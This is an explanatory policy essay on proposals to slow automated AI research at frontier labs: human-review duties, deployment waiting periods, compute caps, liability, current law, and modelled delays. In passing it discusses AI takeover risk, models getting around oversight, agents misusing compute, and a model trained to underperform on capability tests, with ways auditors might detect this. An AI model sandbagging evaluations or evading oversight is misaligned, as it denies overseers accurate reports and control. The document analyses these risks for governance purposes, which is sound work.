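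Gan's model of three racing labs partly supports each side, though it leaves out persuasion. In the model, a lab that slows down alone reduces the danger, so its restraint does more than change which lab leads. But most of the reduction comes only when all three slow down, which no lab can bring about by itself.

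## What would an imposed limit require, and how much would it slow AI progress?

A law could at once slow every lab it covers. Lawmakers could require people to review certain work before a lab uses it, or make labs wait before using a new model for research. They could also cap research computing or the rate of capability gains, or make labs pay for the harm that unreviewed work causes.

| Limit | Does the pace depend on what people can check? | Who could verify compliance | How a lab could comply in form only |
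|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to review | Yes, directly | Auditors who test reviewers and question staff | Approve work unread or label it low-risk |
| Waiting period | No, the number of days is fixed | Auditors who can see which model did which work | Let the days pass without testing anything |
| Cap on compute or capability | Only indirectly | Auditors who check chip records or test models | Relabel capability research or have another company do it |
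| Liability | Only if skipping a check costs the lab more than doing it | Courts and insurers, mostly after the harm | Keep paperwork that shows care |

Limits that are easier to verify are less closely tied to people's ability to check AI work. An auditor can count days or chip-hours from records, but can't tell from an approval record whether the reviewer understood the work.

### A duty to review

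If the law required human review, a shortage of reviewers would limit how fast a lab could legally work. Anthropic was merging more than 30,000 changes a day into its shared code in September 2026. If a person had to read each one, and each took half an hour, the reading would take about 15,000 hours a day, or almost 1,900 people working eight hours each. With 500 reviewers, the company could merge 8,000 changes a day, and it could go faster only by hiring more people or making changes easier to check. A rule that covered only the riskiest tenth would need about 190 reviewers and would leave 27,000 changes a day to machines.

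*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*, a 2025 paper by Joshua Clymer and colleagues, recommends that developers thoroughly understand the safety-critical details of how they train and test their systems, even after AI takes over much of that work. It also recommends that they detect AI agents that misuse computing power, tell governments quickly about new catastrophic risks, and protect critical software from theft. The paper starts from a 2024 statement in which scientists from several countries said that no AI system should improve itself or other AI systems without explicit human approval and assistance. Clymer and colleagues point out that nobody has settled what counts as meaningful approval.

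Because of that gap, a lab could comply by having people approve work without reading it. In Anthropic's experiment, the testers who approved an agent's commands caught only 13.6% of the dangerous ones. An auditor could check for this weakness by planting known faults among real changes and counting how many the reviewers catch. The audits that Bodkin and colleagues propose, in which outsiders question researchers about their own projects, test understanding more directly. But they take skilled people's time, so the auditors would soon run short of oversight bandwidth too.

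A lab could also avoid a rule about merging code by running experiments from code that it never merges. A required review before each large training run would be harder to avoid, because a lab starts few of these runs and they use a lot of chips. By then, however, the run may include hundreds of changes that nobody has read, and reviewers would have to judge them all together.

### A waiting period

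Amodei's November outline would make a lab wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve the capabilities of later ones, and a qualified agency could extend the wait substantially. The lab could sell the model during the wait. The AI Futures Project considers this an advantage of such rules, because the public would probably get each model before the lab used it to develop the next one.

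The length of the wait wouldn't depend on how much work people had to check. At its September rate, Anthropic would merge 1.8 million changes during a 60-day wait, most of them written by older models, and the rule wouldn't require anyone to read any of them. Researchers would have time to test the new model, but a lab could leave it untested. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports Amodei's claim that Anthropic's pretraining delay helped it find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. A less careful lab could spend the same weeks preparing experiments to run once the wait ended.

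*Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes a more demanding version that ties the wait to testing. The waiting period would start when the developer sent an auditor a hash, a short fingerprint of the model's exact weights. Until the period ended, the developer could use that version only for safety testing. The period would initially last 10 days and might later rise to 90, and the auditor could release a named version early in an emergency, for example to counter a model that was already causing damage. A developer could still test carelessly for 10 days. To prevent that, the rule would have to make the wait last until the model met some condition, an option annawang also mentions. The pace of AI progress would then depend on how long the checking took.

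The definition of a covered model also matters. Amodei's wait applies to a model with "significantly greater capabilities", so a lab could improve its models in steps too small to trigger it. In annawang's version, a model family falls under the rule as soon as any version is substantially more capable than the last one to complete its wait, so small steps that add up to a large gain still trigger the rule.

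Someone would also have to confirm that the new model stayed out of capability research. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) argues that nearly any limit on what goes into AI research, including a delay on internal deployment, depends on audited records of how a lab uses its chips. Without them, a lab could do the forbidden work on unmonitored chips. Auditors would have to decide which of a model's tasks count as AI research, which the AI Futures Project thinks they could learn to do with some practice.

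### A cap on compute or capability

In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) describe how a cap on research computing could work. A lab would log every job that runs on its chips, including who started it and, depending on the job, which model and data it used. AI classifiers and people would sort the jobs by whether they could improve capabilities. The lab would publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor would verify them. In their example, the cap cuts capability research from 66% of a lab's compute to 20%, while the share used to serve customers rises from about a fifth to about half.

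A cap would relieve reviewers somewhat, because a lab with fewer research chips can run fewer agents. But the lab could still run far too many agents for its reviewers. If Anthropic had been using 66% of its compute for capability research, and a 15% cap cut its agents' output in proportion, the company would still merge about 6,800 changes a day, nearly three times as many as in May.

The cap would slow research more than it slowed code review. By Greenblatt's rough rule for the pace of AI research, cutting research's share of compute from 66% to 15% would reduce the pace to about half if only experiments lost chips, and to about a quarter if the AI researchers also lost them in the same proportion. The effect would fade, because a cap on the share of compute doesn't limit the total. If a lab's compute grew by 180% a year, it would be back to its original number of research chips after about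 17 months.

In the post that introduces their proposal, Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion by about a year. They think a year's delay would most likely not be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use the time to set up something more durable.

A lab could cheat by labelling capability research as something else, or by paying another company to do it. Dean and Larsen think their basic method is too weak to verify a slowdown if labs are determined to get around it, but argue that extra auditing could limit the error to about 6%. They also want companies to make these disclosures in documents where false statements have legal consequences, such as financial reports.

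Lawmakers could instead limit the resulting capabilities. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests tracking them with a combined benchmark score, with some tests kept private. A lab might train its model to underperform on the tests, but the AI Futures Project thinks auditors could probably detect this by fine-tuning the model on research tasks and having AI systems search the lab's records for such training.

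The same group considered a ceiling on risk the ideal rule, if regulators could make it work. Independent assessors would estimate each company's chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and the government might set the limit at 1% a month. That is very high, since three companies at the limit would together reach a 40% chance in about 17 months. A risk ceiling could come close to tying the pace to human checking, because assessors could treat a long queue of unread work as a reason to slow down. But it relies on judgements that labs would press assessors to soften, and that a government could use against a company it disliked. By December, Lifland (2026) preferred compute caps to rules that block models according to their capabilities and safeguards, in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*.

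A regulator also has to decide where the compute for safety research comes from. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a lab that can take this compute from capability research or from customers. In the model, moving compute from customers to safety work early on cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51% without delaying any capability. That is within one percentage point of the best rule Gan tested that also cuts capability research. So if safety research mainly lacks chips, a government might reduce the risk considerably without slowing AI down. More chips would achieve less if safety research lacks people who can judge the results.

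### Liability

Liability lets a lab set its own pace but makes faults more expensive for it. In the earlier example, a fault would cost outsiders $100 million, and a lab with a close rival would review its work if it expected to bear more than 1.6% of that harm. It would therefore review if victims could trace one fault in ten to it and win full damages, since it would then expect to bear 10%. If they could trace only one in a hundred, it would skip the review unless courts multiplied the damages to make up for untraced faults.

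Catalini and colleagues include the effect of liability in their model, but their work also suggests a weakness in relying on it. A lab that has to pay for faults will use the cheapest method that seems to prevent them, which may be a second AI system with the same blind spots as the first. Liability therefore limits AI progress to the pace of human review only where the lab believes that people catch costly faults that machines miss.

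Courts act after the harm, so nobody has to inspect the lab's work beforehand, although an insurer might insist on it. Under a negligence rule, the lab can defend itself by showing reasonable care, which gives it a reason to collect signed approvals even if nobody read the work. Strict liability removes that reason, because the lab pays for the harm however careful it was.

Liability is also better suited to ordinary faults than to the disasters that most worry people who want a limit. The hundreds of billions of dollars of damage that Amodei fears from misaligned agents might exceed what a lab could pay, and nobody could sue after an AI takeover.

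### From an open letter to draft legislation

In a July 2026 letter, employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, counts more than 1,300 signatories and divides their case into three claims: that labs are close to fully automating AI research, that doing so would pose serious risks, and that having the option to slow it down is a good response. The letter didn't choose a mechanism. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, thinks choosing one is the main difficulty, because favouring pacing is much easier than defending any of the flawed ways to do it.

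The Institute for Progress made 23 recommendations, most of which would prepare for a limit. They include laws on transparency about automated research, at least $84 million a year for the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and a data centre in which outsiders could verify all the computing. If a limit became necessary, the institute would define the research activities likely to cause severe harm and set thresholds for them. A lab that crossed a threshold would have incentives to move staff and computing power to serving customers or to safety research. The institute doesn't propose a speed for automated research, which could still be much faster than today's research under a limit.

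The AI Futures Project proposes stricter measures, starting with a temporary pause in capability gains. Labs would then have to devote perhaps 70% of their compute to customers, 25% to safety research and 5% to improving capabilities. They would publish nearly all the code and results from the safety share, so a lab that used it for capability research would give its discoveries to rivals. Instead of these shares, a rule could limit labs to using models that had finished training at least nine months earlier.

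The group's *AI 2040: Plan A* describes an international limit that would make all AI research public and require inspections strong enough to catch a government that cheated. It would also leave many chips idle or doing other work, so AI could progress very fast if the agreement collapsed. The plan therefore includes mutual deterrence, in which each side could destroy the other's computing power. The group estimates that the United States could gain about a year by acting alone, while an agreement could gain years or even decades.

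Besides the waiting period, Amodei's outline would require companies to assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or using it internally. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models, and every lab would have to admit embedded evaluators. The government could block internal training as well as public releases if the risk to the public was unacceptable. A company could meet all these requirements while people read very little of the AI's work, unless an assessor judged that practice too dangerous.

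States may act before Congress does. On 18 November, California's governor received recommendations to cap recursive self-improvement and embed auditors in labs, according to *We’re Going to Send California 23,552 Calls To Delay Superintelligence* (Ben AI Safety, 2026), a post that asks Californians to lobby for these measures.

### What current law requires

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, already covers some internal use of AI models. Large frontier developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, which must cover internal use of their models, including the chance that a model gets around oversight. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, they must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks from internal use. Developers can be fined up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, signed that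 December, requires large developers to publish their safety protocols and report serious incidents within 72 hours.

The EU AI Act sets more requirements for human oversight, but mainly for systems that companies sell or use in sensitive areas such as hiring. Providers of these high-risk systems have to design them so that people can oversee them and stay aware of the tendency to trust a machine too much. When a system identifies someone remotely from biometric data, two competent people normally have to confirm the match separately before anyone acts on it. The Act largely exempts research and development before a system or model reaches the market, but companies that sell the most powerful general-purpose models in Europe do have to assess and reduce systemic risks, including risks from development.

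None of these laws specifies how much AI-made work people must review or how fast a lab may go relative to its reviewers. A lab could merge 30,000 unread changes a day and still comply with SB 53, as long as it published its approach to the risk, followed that approach and met the reporting rules. Dean and Larsen suggest that labs first put their compute disclosures in the framework that SB 53 already requires. The figures would then be public, but they would not show how much of the AI-made work people had checked.

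### Why a 60-day wait gains about four months

In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) tested Amodei's waiting period in the AI Futures Project's takeoff model, which simulates how AI progress speeds up as AI does more of the research. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks (*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, 2025). In the model, a 14-day wait would delay ASI by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126. The delays are short because research continues during the wait with the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse than the new one.

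A simple calculation shows how the delay builds up. Suppose each new model makes research 1.5 times as fast as the one before. During the wait, the lab works at the old model's speed, so it does in 60 days what the new model would have helped it do in 40. For each generation of models,

delay = wait × (1 − old speed / new speed)

which comes to 20 days here. Six generations would add up to 120 days of delay from 360 days of waiting. With a 14-day wait, the delay would be a little under 5 days per generation, or 28 days in total. The takeoff model is much more detailed than this, but its results are of a similar size. Häggström's figure of 84 days for six 14-day waits counted every day of waiting as lost, and Gould and Bostock's result for a 14-day wait is less than half of that.

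Lifland, whose group built the model, gets similar numbers for waits of 60 to 90 days. These waits would delay an AI that fully automates AI research by about two months, and one that can do nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. Roughly half of the delay comes after AI research is fully automated. The AI Futures Project considers time at that stage more valuable, because the risks are greater and stronger AI can help with safety research.

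The estimates depend on several assumptions:

- Lifland assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model, which he calls generous. A rule that covered only major new models would achieve less.
- The model projects a fixed growth in computing power, so a lab can't make up for the wait by buying more chips.
- It also assumes that AI quickly becomes better at judging which research is worth doing. *AI Takeoff* (2026), a variant posted on LessWrong, makes AI improve much more slowly at judging whether a measured gain is a real one, and the arrival of AI that beats top experts moves from June 2027 to February 2029.
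- Lifland's figures are the medians of wide ranges of outcomes, so the true delay could be much shorter or longer.

Any such estimate also shrinks if labs break the rule. Unusually, the *AI Takeoff* model includes the time researchers spend overseeing agents, and its discussion of pacing adds the work they would have to do if a rule required people to understand and take responsibility for the results. Adding this work would simulate a limit tied to what people can check, whereas the 126-day figure comes from a fixed delay.

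A 60-day wait would gain about a third of a year, well short of the "extra year or two" that Amodei hopes for. If the delay grew in proportion to the wait, gaining one year would require a wait of nearly six months, and gaining two would require almost a year. The wait may need to be even longer, because the 60-day wait in Gould and Bostock's results is more than four times as long as the 14-day one but causes only 3.4 times the delay. The nine-month wait suggested by the AI Futures Project would come closer to Amodei's aim than his own 60 to 90 days.

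*Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (2026) favours combining a compute cap with a waiting period if politics allowed, because the cap slows research immediately and the waiting period has more effect later. Delaying only training may achieve little, because other research continues. Lifland's group estimates that Anthropic's six-week postponement of pretraining would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though they suspect the true delay is slightly longer.

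### Who would set the pace

Some critics think the leading companies want rules that suit them. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios in *AI leaders beg* (2026). The term means that an industry controls the regulation meant to restrain it. Karpf, who comes from a different political direction, makes a similar criticism in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026). He writes that he believes Amodei is sincere, but that Amodei's September proposals all benefit Anthropic, since they would make rivals adopt testing that the company already does.

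OpenAI's proposals give some support to this suspicion. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) finds that the company's framework for regulating frontier AI is far more specific about preemption (federal law overriding state laws) than about how to measure dangerous capabilities or who would assess them. If Congress adopted the specific parts first, companies could escape state rules before a working federal system existed.

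The accusation that limits protect the leading labs applies less well to the waiting period. It would apply to models that advance the frontier, so it would delay the leading lab most, while a lab that was catching up might be able to use its newest model at once. Testing requirements and embedded evaluators are more likely to protect the leaders, because large companies can afford them more easily.

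Karpf also doubts that evaluators could restrain a lab without government power behind them. Bank supervisors have authority because the law puts them there and the government can punish the bank. An evaluator with a desk at Anthropic would either earn a salary like the staff's, paid by people invested in the company, or earn much less and eventually apply for a job there. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen's auditing of Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001. He also cites Lina Khan, former chair of the Federal Trade Commission, who said the commission could do much more to hold the industry liable for harm.

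This is an argument for a limit that the companies don't design, rather than for no limit, and it also affects which kind to choose. The AI Futures Project points out that a compute cap applies equally to every frontier company, so a government would find it hard to use against one of them, and a secret exemption would be easier to expose. A duty to review is easier to abuse than a waiting period or a compute cap because it relies more on judgement.

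### Rivals who don't slow down

An American law could slow American labs while others kept going. Amodei gives this as a reason not to pause, writing that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". In the summer of 2026, the AI Futures Project estimated that China was about four to eight months behind. A 126-day delay is about four months, so it would erase a four-month lead if Chinese labs kept up their pace.

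Slowing American labs might also slow Chinese ones, because much of China's progress comes from training on the outputs of American models and using algorithms that Americans discovered. The AI Futures Project estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American labs stopped completely. It adds that racing ahead with poor security could let China steal the strongest models soon after American labs built them.

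In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, a paper from the research organisation Forethought, Parrack (2026) argues that the main American advantage over China is about nine times as much AI computing power, not a lead of a few months. As AI does more of the research, a country with more chips can run more AI researchers, so the United States could slow down and still be able to speed up again. That advantage depends partly on export controls, and Parrack considers what would happen if they failed.

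These arguments support a delay of months. A longer delay would probably require China to slow down too. Amodei wants the United States to seek coordination with China while keeping its export controls, and the two governments have taken steps towards an incident hotline. Lifland doubts that a year or two would be enough to learn how to make superintelligent AI safe, so he wants a pause as soon as possible, followed by serious negotiations with China. He would resume development only if China seemed determined to race regardless, and would then go as slowly as possible without losing the lead.

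### Is the evidence strong enough?

A limit on recursive self-improvement makes little sense if self-improvement barely speeds up progress. The Institute for Progress found good evidence that labs are automating more of their research, but limited evidence that this makes AI improve faster. In August 2026, Epoch AI's benchmarks showed no recent acceleration, although Anthropic's own tests did. METR later estimated a roughly twofold speedup at Anthropic, which strengthened the case that self-improvement is fast. Constantin reports that Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for the latest leap in its Gemini models the day before Amodei's November essay.

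Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disputes METR's guess that AI caused perhaps 80% of that speedup. He argues that a lab whose researchers become more productive will also buy more computing power for their experiments, and that accounting for this puts AI's share below half. If he is right, a cap on research compute would restrain more of the acceleration than a wait that affects only the newest model.

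Forecasts have also moved quickly, so a law based on today's forecasts could soon look too strict or too weak. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues' *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) gives forecasts of when AI could replace a company's human researchers. Before METR's report, the forecaster who expected the fastest progress gave a 50% chance that this would happen before 2029. After it, all the forecasters expected it in 2027. The report covered only one company, but it moved their forecasts by about a year.

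A waiting period adjusts to this uncertainty better than other limits. Under the delay formula, if each new model made research only 5% faster than the last, a 60-day wait would delay each generation by about three days, and the lab could sell the model throughout. If the loop was fast, the same wait would cause a much longer delay, which is what its supporters want in that case. The AI Futures Project thinks sceptics might accept such a rule for this reason. A duty to review and a cap on compute would impose large burdens even if the loop turned out to be weak.
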